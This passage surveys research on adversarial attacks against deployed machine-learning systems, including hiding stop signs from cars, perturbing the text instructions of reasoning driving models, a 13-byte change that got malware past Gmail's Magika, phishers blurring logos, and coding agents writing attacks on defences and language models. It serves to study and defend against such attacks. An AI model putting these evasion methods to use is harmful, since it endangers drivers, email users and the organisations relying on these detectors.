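The attack by Eykholt and colleagues shows how much the calculation can change a result. Against the detector used to compute it, its success rates over six five-metre ranges, starting with the nearest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, an average of 56.8%. But if the car memorises a sign in the time it takes to travel five metres, the attack must succeed in all six ranges, and multiplying the rates gives 0.65%. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds and many values of t and got 6.6%. The same procedure lowered the success rate of the attack by Zhao and colleagues from 87.1% to 45.1%, and of the one by Jia and colleagues from 47.5% to 5.2%. When the researchers tried the attacks on six other academic models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the result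 on the cars.

The choice of metric can also change which attack looks stronger. Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding attack and a fake sign. Against a known model, the hiding attack was about three times as successful per frame. When the system's memory is taken into account, the hiding attack scores 45.1% and the fake sign 87.6%. One of the paper's main refinements was to nest a small pattern inside a larger one to cover different distances. This raised the per-frame success of fake signs from under 70% to over 80%, but the system-level score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because even the simple version almost always succeeded at least once.

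These scores depend heavily on the memorisation time t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The cars memorised a sign after seeing it for one second, the shortest time in the test, but they may need much less. In the example with 90% success per moment, a memorisation time of one second leaves fewer than three moments at 25 mph, and the hiding attack has a 75% chance of success. With a time of 0.05 seconds, there are about 54 moments and the chance falls to 0.3%. The scores also depend on the assumption that moments are independent. Neighbouring frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, so an attack may tend to succeed or fail for a whole approach. In the extreme case, where every moment in an approach has the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the fake sign 10%.

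By the same formula, the low speed of the tests favoured the cars. A car at 5 mph gets five times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 25 mph. With fifty chances instead of ten, the hiding attack's probability of success would fall from 35% to 0.5%. An attack that failed on the parking roof could therefore do better on a road.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because C1 doesn't memorise signs and still resisted all six attempts. C2, the only car the attacks fooled, has a memory. If memory were the main protection, one would expect the opposite. The attacks may not have transferred to the models inside most of the cars, which the researchers could not inspect.

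Wang and colleagues didn't try fake signs on the cars, so the evidence for the advantage of fake signs comes from the formula and academic models. That advantage is consistent with a 2019 experiment by Morgulis and colleagues, in which altered speed-limit signs fooled a production car. But that experiment used a different car, and the car misread a sign rather than seeing one where there was none. An attacker could also make a car see a stop sign by putting up an ordinary one.

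### Hiding a sign at the wrong distance

Some of the same researchers had earlier found another way a high error rate can leave a car's driving unchanged. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attacks meant to hide them from detectors, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then ran a complete set of driving software in a simulator, deleting stop sign detections to match the measured rates as the car approached the sign at 25 to 35 mph.

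The most effective attack hid the stop sign from the detector it targeted 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. However, the simulated car never ran the stop sign under any of the attacks.

The attacks worked mostly at distances that didn't matter for braking. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign well from further away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car's tracking software needs only a few detections in a row to register an object, so it registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

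Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for the whole car. They started from how large a sign looks to a camera:

s = f × L / D

When a car approaches a stop sign at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. The sign therefore appears 30 pixels wide in about four times as many frames as it appears 60 pixels wide. Earlier attacks gave all sizes equal weight, while the redesigned attacks weighted each size by how often it occurs. They also ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop or couldn't yet see the sign. With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. With either change alone, it did so in less than 30%.

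So the original 0% was due more to how researchers had designed the attacks than to how well the driving software resisted them. It also depended on the tracking and braking parameters. When the team varied these at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. Without any redesign, an adversarial T-shirt that another team had designed to hide a pedestrian made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

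The simulated car dropped a sign from its memory after failing to detect it in a number of frames. Three of the four commercial cars would have kept the sign in memory, so the redesigned attack might be much less effective against them. The later study excluded this attack because nobody had shown that it could transfer to an unknown model.

### Tests in which the software drives

In a *closed-loop* test, the software's commands move the vehicle, which changes what the cameras record next. A small error can grow over time, or the software can correct it. Most such tests use simulators because simulated crashes cause no injuries or damage.

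In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They knew the weights of each program's image model, but they didn't use knowledge of the program's other code and couldn't change that code. They placed computed patches in the scene, for example on the road. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, but only after the researchers corrected for the simulator's lighting and colours.

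Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane fooled the models but at first failed to steer the car. One program's model predicted a left turn into the oncoming lane, but the car drove straight on. This program and one of the others compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS if the two differ too much. Even when Wong and colleagues replaced the model's output entirely with a constant left turn, both cars stayed in their lanes. With the GPS rules switched off, the patch worked on one program but not on the other, whose steering controller probably smoothed out the error.

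The programs' designers had added these rules to catch ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The rules compare directions, so they don't flag a car that stops where it shouldn't, which may be why the stopping attacks were so much easier. An attacker who could also falsify the GPS signal would face a weaker defence. The study covered only two locations and only programs from 2021 and 2022. As far as the researchers know, none of these programs drives a real car.

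Newer tests show that a system's other parts don't always protect it from an attack on one part. In *AD²* (2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues disturbed only the cameras of two driving programs in the CARLA simulator that also use a laser scanner. They scored each drive from 0 to 100 by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrank with each collision or traffic violation. Blurring every frame, which sound waves can do by interfering with a camera's stabiliser, cut one program's score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5.

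Weaker attacks had erratic effects. One that changed no pixel value by more than four steps left the first program with a score of 23 when it altered every frame, but only 1.1 when it altered every fourth frame. Some kinds of simulated electromagnetic interference did no harm. All the drives used a single route of 1,130 metres, so much may have depended on whether an error coincided with a pedestrian or a red light. The attacks generally harmed the second program less, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. Even without an attack, however, the controller made the car stop so often that the car ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

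Driving models that explain their decisions in words add another possible gap between fooling a model and fooling the system. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues attacked two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a short piece of reasoning and predict a path. They scrambled words, changed capitals or altered letters in the models' text instructions at random, without searching for the most damaging change. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the car measurably further off its path in up to 72% of cases and changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62%. The two effects were only weakly related, so an attack that changed the reasoning could leave the driving normal, and the car could also drive badly while the reasoning stayed normal. The attacker needs a way to alter the text that reaches the car, and the researchers found that simple filtering rules removed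 much of the weakness.

Experiments with real vehicles can still test unrealistic attacks. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran closed-loop tests on a small robot car, with ten trials per attack. An iterative gradient attack moved the steering value by 0.42 on average, but its perturbations were about seven times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and the attacker had already broken into the car's software. An attacker with that access could more simply overwrite the steering command, which moved the value by 0.72 and took almost no computing time. Projecting false lane markings onto the floor moved it by 0.27 without any break-in.

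In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi and produced errors of up to about 8 metres in the predicted path. The predictions never reached the car's controls, so the attack succeeded only against the model, even though the car was moving. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the model in OpenPilot misjudge the distance to a nearby vehicle by 34 metres on average, but didn't test how a car would respond.

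The result depends on the form of the attack as well as the form of the test. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that pixel changes recomputed for every frame gave driving models a collision rate of 38.4% on recorded drives. A single fixed patch, which is closer to what someone could stick on a real object, gave a rate of 13.6%.

### Gmail's malware detection

In one clear case outside driving, fooling a single model did defeat a deployed product. Gmail scans attachments for malware, and its most thorough scanners specialise in particular file types. A neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type, which determines which scanner receives it. Google had published Magika, and the public copy was identical to the one Gmail used.

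Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, while the file still worked. To test whether fooling the model also fooled the system, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They concluded that the security of Gmail's malware detection had depended "in part" on a single neural network.

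Besides fooling Magika, the file had to get past Gmail's other checks, including rules about file names. The researchers' workaround meant that some recipients' computers might not open the file normally. The 90% figure is for Magika alone, and the paper gives no comparable rate for Gmail as a whole.

In the simulated cars, the GPS rules checked the driving model's output against independent information. Gmail's specialised scanners depended on Magika's output, so a wrong answer kept the file away from the scanner most likely to recognise it. Evtimov and colleagues had found the same kind of dependence in other deployed systems. Attackers also had more knowledge of Gmail's model, since anyone could download it and compute an attack on it directly, while the attacks on commercial cars had to transfer to models that nobody outside the manufacturers had seen.

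The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, asked the Gmail team for permission before testing the live service and sent malware only to themselves. They then worked with Google's engineers on a fix. Using a newly trained private copy of Magika cut the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of the lost success by training several substitute models. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, too large a loss for a service that scans billions of emails a day.

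Google instead deployed a version that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. This is the kind of small, replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues had allowed defenders in 2019, and Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote the Gmail study. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file. Against the new version, an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to no longer be the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have made it robust. An attacker could still defeat it by obtaining the private model and its key, or by sending Gmail a very large number of test files.

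## Do real attackers use optimised attacks?

The researchers who got malware past Gmail showed that an optimised attack, in which a program searches for the change that best fools a model, can defeat a deployed product, but they didn't show that criminals use such attacks. The studies of criminals' work described below found plenty of evasion but no confirmed case of anyone computing gradients to achieve it. However, these studies may have missed some cases, because optimised attacks are hard to recognise.

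### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that examines screenshots of web pages. Several image classifiers perform separate tasks, such as identifying a logo or finding a login form, and the system combines their results into a confidence score. If the score is inconclusive, the page goes to a human analyst. Phishers never see the score. To find out whether a page has evaded detection, they would have to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it appears on the blocklist.

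The researchers took the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The rest of the pages they checked had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a brand's new logo or a site background that kept changing, as Netflix's does.

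Most of the 100 candidates relied on simple tricks, and some used more than one. Phishers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 had no logo and 12 used a different logo. Less common tricks included stretching the logo, putting a pattern behind it, and misspelling login words, as in "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name. Spammers in 2005 drew noise over their advertisements to defeat the same kind of software.

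Even if a program had computed all 100, they would make up only 2.2% of the pages inspected. But the sample over-represents clumsy attacks and leaves out the best ones, because no analyst saw the pages that fooled the detector into a confident mistake. Biggio and Roli advised attackers to aim for that kind of mistake. The researchers also judged by eye, and nobody can see a change of a few brightness steps in a screenshot. An ordinary-looking page that still confused the detector might have struck them as odd, but they could not have seen why.

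It is also hard to prove how an attack was made. A phisher may blur a logo by hand, or a program may try 500 degrees of blur and keep the one that works best, and the two pictures could be identical. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how anyone made these pages. Short of asking the attacker, they see some hope in digital forensics. Their conclusion that phishers don't compute gradients therefore rests partly on incentives, since the simple tricks work and phishers have little reason to try anything more complicated.

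Attackers who use simple tricks may still be optimising in a looser sense. A phisher who puts up many versions of a page and copies the ones that stay off the blocklists is slowly searching by trial and error. The logs are better evidence against the use of gradients than against this kind of search.

### Phishing pages that detectors missed

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) fill part of the gap by examining pages that detectors had let through. They collected 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands, all reported between July 2021 and July 2023, and tested seven detectors, mostly from published research, on them or on a smaller sample. The six run on the large dataset missed 38.6% of the pages on average, even when they had learned the brand being imitated.

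The researchers then reviewed 6,000 misses, 1,000 for each of the six detectors. One detector, Phishpedia, finds the logo on a page and compares it with a stored list. The reviewers saw a clear reason for 736 of its 1,000 misses. The page showed an outdated logo in 194 cases, had a changed background behind the logo in 157 and had no logo in 88.

The other 264 pages looked much like the real brand's. On 206 of them, Phishpedia located the logo correctly but failed to match it to the brand's. It counts logos as a match only if their similarity is at least 0.83, and 190 of the 206 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be adjusting logos to stay below the threshold while still convincing people.

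Deliberate evasion is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A logo that somebody has redrawn, compressed or copied from an old page would also score a little too low. Phishers had little reason to tune their pages against research detectors in particular. An attack tuned to a commercial product could have transferred to Phishpedia, but a bad copy could produce the same scores.

A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence about incentives. Ji and colleagues made their own phishing pages for 110 brands, using lookalike addresses such as "faceb00k", and altered the logos in various ways.

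| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia caught |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% |
| The most effective of the five computed perturbations | 52.7% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| Removing the logo | 11.4% |

A phisher with any image editor would have done better against this detector than one who computed a perturbation with these methods. However, victims may distrust a page with a blurred or missing logo, and an attacker could probably tune a computed attack further. Still, these results help explain why an attacker would try blurring first.

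### What a lack of incidents shows

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. It held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. The search term "evasion" returned two of them, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

How much this means depends on whether an attack would have got into the database. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a probability p that criminals use optimised attacks. If they do, there is a probability q that a record of it would exist. After a search that finds no record, the probability should fall to

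p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is 50% and q is 80%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 17%. If q is 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an empty search can be strong evidence about one kind of attacker and very weak evidence about another.

If optimised attacks were in widespread use, q should be high, because a tool that thousands of phishers ran would produce many similar pages and give security companies many chances to notice the pattern. In 2020, the research firm Gartner wrongly predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data. If anything close to that had happened, the search would surely have found more than a handful of reports.

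For a careful intruder who attacks one company, q is low, because somebody has to notice the attack, realise that a model was involved, and be willing to publish the fact. A successful evasion tends to go unnoticed. An earlier survey by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found practitioners who reported real cases of poisoning and evasion, so the true number of attacks on models isn't zero. The database search is also more than four years old and doesn't cover what attackers have done since.

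### Contests with a score to beat

Contests can show how skilled people attack a model if the organisers record what they do. In the phishing contest of 2021, each team received the HTML of ten phishing pages and had to change it so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a phishing probability for every query, and a page beat a detector if the probability was below 0.1. With ten pages and seven detectors, a perfect score was 70 points, and ties went to the team with the fewest queries. The contest ran for 42 days with a public leaderboard.

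Four teams got all 70 points:

| Place | Queries | What Apruzzese and colleagues could tell about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two researchers from Kaspersky; first submission on day 31, last on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; first submission on day 5, last on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Submissions from day 17 to day 42, probably automated |

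Submitting a page counted as seven queries, one for each detector, so a team that succeeded on every first attempt would still have used 70. The winners used 320, between four and five times that minimum.

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, and the fourth team's used 31 times as many. The order may be nearly the reverse for the amount of people's time each attack took. The winners changed the pages' code by hand, using their detailed knowledge of HTML, while the fourth team probably left a program running. Apruzzese and colleagues also compare the winners, who took 84 person-days (two people over 42 days), with the person in third place, who worked alone and took 12.

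The 84 is only an upper limit, and probably a loose one, because the winners said they had waited to see how others did. They submitted nine pages that beat every detector seven hours after the runner-up had finished, and completed the tenth the same day. Nobody outside the team knows how many hours they had worked by then. The organisers recorded when teams submitted pages but not when they sent individual queries, so a team may have been busy or idle in the days before its first submission. The contest shows that a query count is a poor measure of effort, but doesn't provide a better measure.

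The leaderboard affected the choice of method too. The winners first considered copying the detectors by sending them many queries and training a substitute, a standard technique in research papers, but gave up the idea because the leaders were using so few queries. Where the number of queries doesn't matter, the fourth team's approach would have been just as good, since it earned the same 70 points, so the contest doesn't show that expertise beats automated search. It does show that people choose between the two according to the resources each one requires, even when the detectors return the exact scores that an optimiser needs.

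A malware contest in 2020 had a similar result. Participants first built detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware and flag no more than 1% of harmless files. Other participants then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector combined a learned model with known malware signatures and a check for attackers probing it with queries. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

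### What practitioners worry about

If optimised attacks were common, we might expect the people who run machine learning systems to worry about them. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several studies of their views. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Most did not know how to respond to one, and their main worry was poisoned training data. A year later, many developers admitted to Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues found that most of the developers they interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system, although a third felt insecure about it. In another study that year, a typical response from practitioners to questions about countermeasures was "Why do so?"

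These answers are poor evidence about attackers, because people who have never thought about securing a model aren't looking for attacks on it. Their lack of concern may reflect ignorance as much as safety. The studies do explain why few companies have paid for defences.

### Which research assumptions fit real deployments

A more informative question is what an attacker could do to the systems that companies run. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

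| Assumption about the attacker or target | Papers that made it | Practitioners whose systems fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Can submit inputs and inspect the model (white-box evasion) | Many | 4.1% |
| Can submit inputs but not inspect the model (black-box evasion) | Many | 34.6% |
| Needs or gets between 100 and 1,000 queries | 8 of 11 on black-box evasion | 4.8% |
| Can alter 10% to 30% of the training data | 13 of 16 on poisoning, 20 of 32 on backdoors | Under 10.7% |
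| Targets a company that adapts a model made elsewhere | 12 of 32 on backdoors | 48.1% |

(A backdoor is a hidden pattern that an attacker trains into a model and later uses to trigger a chosen answer.)

Each of the six types of attack in the survey was possible against at least one practitioner's system, so none of the research was about a purely imaginary situation. But the research often assumed that attackers had more access than these systems allowed. Most commonly, outsiders could only submit inputs and see the outputs, as 32.8% of practitioners reported. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Practitioners' knowledge of AI security made no measurable difference to how much access their systems allowed, which suggests that companies set these limits for other reasons.

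The mismatch between papers and practice over queries is smaller than it looks. Companies tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number, and Grosse and colleagues point out that most papers assume a number in between. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. In total, about 24% of the practitioners sampled allowed more than 1,000 queries, so the typical black-box attack in a paper could run against roughly a quarter of these systems. Attacks that need fewer than 100 could run against considerably more.

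The survey also found that industrial data differs from research data. More than half of the practitioners worked with inputs with 10 to 1,000 features, and few used the large photographs common in image research. About 38% relied on an expert in the field their data came from, and an attacker might need similar expertise to know which changes to the data are plausible.

The figures describe access, and a system that outsiders can query may never have been attacked. They also cover only access that practitioners knew about. A company that puts a model in a phone app may consider it private, although anyone with the app has a copy. A 2021 study of mobile apps that used machine learning found that 41% did nothing to protect their models. The 4.1% for white-box access could therefore be too low. Blank answers also lower it slightly, because Grosse and colleagues calculated their percentages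 from all 271 participants, a quarter of whom skipped at least one question about access.

### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors are a good test of the practical obstacles because real and often skilled attackers try to get past them. These detectors watch a network's traffic and raise alarms that only its administrators see. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 and worked out what each would require.

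Most research attacks directly change the detector's features, which are numbers it calculates from the traffic, such as the length of a connection or the size of its largest packet. An outsider can't edit these numbers and can only send different packets, which is much more restrictive. If a packet's header gives a false length, the receiving computer throws the packet away. Changing the packet's content may disable the attack it carries. Nobody can make a connection shorter while lengthening all the gaps between its packets, and some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't write.

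elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches that seemed practical, and each had a catch:

- **Random padding.** An attacker who controls a computer inside the network adds up to 100 random bytes to its packets. This needs no knowledge of the detector, but it can make the traffic easier to catch, and the attacker won't find out.
- **Indirect signs.** The attacker watches response times, processor use and lost packets to guess how the detector is reacting. These also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting enough of them means staying on the network for a long time.
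- **A substitute detector.** The attacker trains a model on intercepted traffic and designs packets that get past it. The published version gave the attacker half of the real detector's training data, which few intruders could obtain.

The first of these involves no optimisation at all, and it is the one that asks least of the attacker.

Even an attacker who obtained the model's gradients might not be able to use them for long. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic and attacked them with full knowledge of each model. Accuracy dropped sharply. They then retrained the detectors on the next day's traffic, without adding any adversarial examples, and repeated the attack using the old gradients. All three detectors were back above 90% accuracy, and they were still above it a day later.

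Lowd and Meek saw a similar effect with spam filters in 2005. The new result is encouraging for defenders because the attacker had generous powers, including direct control of the features. But it covers only three days of a single dataset from 2018 and doesn't include an attack designed to survive retraining. The researchers also note that an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to handle correctly.

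The same two researchers continue to use attacks that they consider unrealistic. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they tested about 2,200 detector designs against an attacker with complete knowledge, and found that small networks with fewer features resisted best. They justify assuming complete knowledge with the usual argument that a design that resists such an attacker should also resist weaker ones. They add that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the 2026 claim rests on evidence from 2022.

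### Whether coding agents have changed the cost

The argument from incentives assumes that optimised attacks are expensive. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos attributed most of the cost to engineering. AI agents that write and test code could make that engineering much cheaper.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an agent can produce adversarial images that defeat a defence for image classifiers, given the paper describing the defence and its code. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, which left defences from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as student exercises with easy-to-follow code.

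In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real research defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, up from 13% for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the success rate on the exercises rose only from 75% to 79%. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures reflect early 2025. More recently, agents in *Claudini* devised new optimised attacks on language models that beat the existing methods.

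These results show that research attacks are becoming easier to produce, but they are weaker evidence about crime. The agents had the defence's code, whereas a phisher usually has neither the detector nor its scores. Carlini and colleagues also warn that research code is messier and less documented than the code in commercial products, though also much smaller. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can produce what Berlin described, a stream of varied attacks that still work after a security company has seen the first few hundred.

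Coding agents also make simple attacks easier. An agent that can write an optimiser can just as easily produce a thousand phishing pages with different fonts, crops and backgrounds, and those tricks already worked without agents. Optimised attacks will become the better choice only if the effort they require falls by more than the effort simple attacks require, or if defenders get much better at stopping simple attacks.

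The change is likely to matter first where attackers already have the model. This was true of Gmail's file-type detector until Google replaced the public copy, and it is still true of unprotected models in phone apps. In these cases the attacker doesn't need to query the model or build a substitute, and writing the attack is a large part of the remaining work.

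## Why realistic attacks have received less attention

The claim that realistic attacks receive little attention can mean that researchers publish few papers on them, that few people cite those papers, that the press ignores the attacks, or that companies don't use the results. The evidence is strongest for the first of these. Few papers in the field test whole systems, even though some of its best-known experiments used physical objects.

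### What the papers test

Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Some 89% used only deep learning, although companies with long-standing databases of customers or transactions often use simpler methods. Just 20% included experiments on a real system.

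The survey covered only security conferences, where one would most expect to find work on real attackers, and papers there also focused on images and benchmarks. This focus therefore isn't confined to machine learning conferences, though the survey can't show which community is worse. Some papers did examine much more than the model. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, attacked the software that shrinks a picture before classification. The shrunken picture showed something different from the original, so the system mislabelled the original even though the model labelled the shrunken picture correctly.

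Research on self-driving cars has a similar imbalance. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers, 85% of them published after 2019. These gave 63 entries because some papers covered several components or both an attack and a defence. Researchers tested a component, such as the object detector, in 90.5% of the entries, but tested how the car drove, either in simulation or on a real vehicle, in only 25.4%. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% of entries included a driving test. These driving-test figures are low for a sample that should favour realism, since the review excluded papers that changed pixels without explaining how an attacker could do this to a car.

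In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from the same four conferences that used machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware. They found that more than half had, at least in part, an "inappropriate threat model", meaning that the paper ignored attacks on its own model. This is a different fault from assuming an unrealistic attacker. They even recommend testing against attackers with full knowledge where possible, an assumption that other critics consider unrealistic.

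More than half of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed evaluated a system at least partly in the laboratory alone, without discussing its practical limits. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 92% of respondents agreed that this happens often in security research. But only 49 of the 135 authors they contacted replied, and those 49 had written 13 of the 30 papers.

Newer counts cover narrower subjects. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers proposing attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. They recorded which practical questions each paper had considered in its design or experiments:

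| Question | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Does the attack fool the model? | 53 |
| Is the altered record valid, with no impossible values? | 44 |
| Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Does it transfer to another model? | 15 |
| Would the record look plausible to an expert? | 11 |
| Does the record still mean the same thing? | 6 |

The last question matters because a numerically small change can alter the right answer. If an attacker changes "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application, the bank may be right to reject it. Only one of the papers measured success by how much money the bank lost.

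Papers on physical attacks also vary in how realistic their tests are. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) looked at papers on attacks on computer vision systems that involve human subjects. Many described their attacks as "real world" but included minimal physical testing, often as an afterthought, and gave few details about the participants. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes studies for often presenting isolated successes, which don't show how limited a patch's performance is. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited.

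### Fame, citations and use by companies

Physical attacks are nevertheless well known among researchers. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for combining defences. Its list of "notable incidents" begins with small stickers that fooled traffic sign detectors, although this was an experiment, not a criminal attack. The paper then tests the tool on the tiny images in CIFAR-10. A realistic attack can evidently be famous enough to motivate a paper without influencing its experiments.

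Citation counts don't show neglect of practical subjects either, at least for tabular data. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, the most cited attack, with 426 citations, was on network intrusion detection, while the most cited general-purpose method had 115. The intrusion detection paper was also the oldest in the review, so it had longer to collect citations, and a paper on a practical subject can still assume an unrealistic attacker. The review doesn't compare physical attacks with digital ones, and none of these studies measured press coverage.

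Companies have been slow to adopt defences. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier research into why companies deploy so few protections for AI systems, and suggest that practitioners worry little because they give outsiders so little access to their models. Slow adoption affects research on bounded perturbations at least as much as research on realistic attacks, so it is poor evidence that realistic attacks in particular have been neglected. The scarcity of papers that test whole systems still needs explaining.

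### The cost of testing a whole system

The best-supported explanation is cost. According to Shen and colleagues, a self-driving research vehicle costs about $250,000, which most academic groups can't afford. They would also need a test track, time to set up the experiment, and a way to keep everyone safe during an attack designed to cause a crash.

Researchers usually test whole systems in neighbouring fields where doing so is easier, which supports this explanation. Using earlier reviews, Shen and colleagues calculated that 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. A drone costs far less than a car, and a researcher can test a speech attack by playing a sound or submitting an audio file. However, the three reviews chose their papers in different ways, and drones and speech recognisers differ from cars in ways other than price.

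Researchers who can't afford a vehicle could use a simulator, so price can't be the only obstacle. Of the papers with system-level tests, eight used simulation and three used real vehicles. Shen and colleagues explain that simulation also takes a lot of engineering, because researchers have to change how the simulator draws the scene or produces its sensor signals before they can test an attack in it. Some questions can be studied without a research vehicle. Wang and colleagues tested road sign attacks on ordinary cars, though they could observe only what each car displayed.

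Lian and colleagues pointed out that smaller physical experiments are also slow and expensive. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* notes that researchers often evaluate patches digitally instead. Its method displays the patches on screens, so researchers can swap them without changing the rest of the setup. For attacks on face recognition, a representative test also needs a varied group of people. Sharif and colleagues had three people wear their printed glasses.

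These studies show that realistic tests are expensive, but researchers weren't asked whether they avoided them because of the cost. The comparison with drones and speech is the closest thing to evidence that they did.

### Closed products and scarce data

Most commercial systems are closed or invisible to outsiders. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a researcher can guess that a social network uses machine learning against spam, but can hardly build a realistic copy of that system without knowing its design.

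Researchers may also learn less from attacking a closed product than a model they control. Pajola and Conti found character changes that made Google Translate produce wrong translations, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes had fooled the translation model or exposed a bug in the software that prepares the text. With a public model, researchers can look inside and find out, so they have a reason to prefer public models even when they could access a commercial one.

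Apruzzese and colleagues also call contacting practitioners a significant barrier. They are judging from experience, but some of them come from industry.

Realistic data can be as hard to obtain as a realistic system. Arp and colleagues found that 90% of the 30 papers they reviewed used data that at least partly failed to represent the security problem. They showed the effect with Android malware, for which only a few public collections exist. In one large collection, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while the malicious ones come mainly from Chinese app stores. They trained a well-known detector, DREBIN, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%. The detector had partly learned which store an app came from, and one of its five strongest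 signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com.

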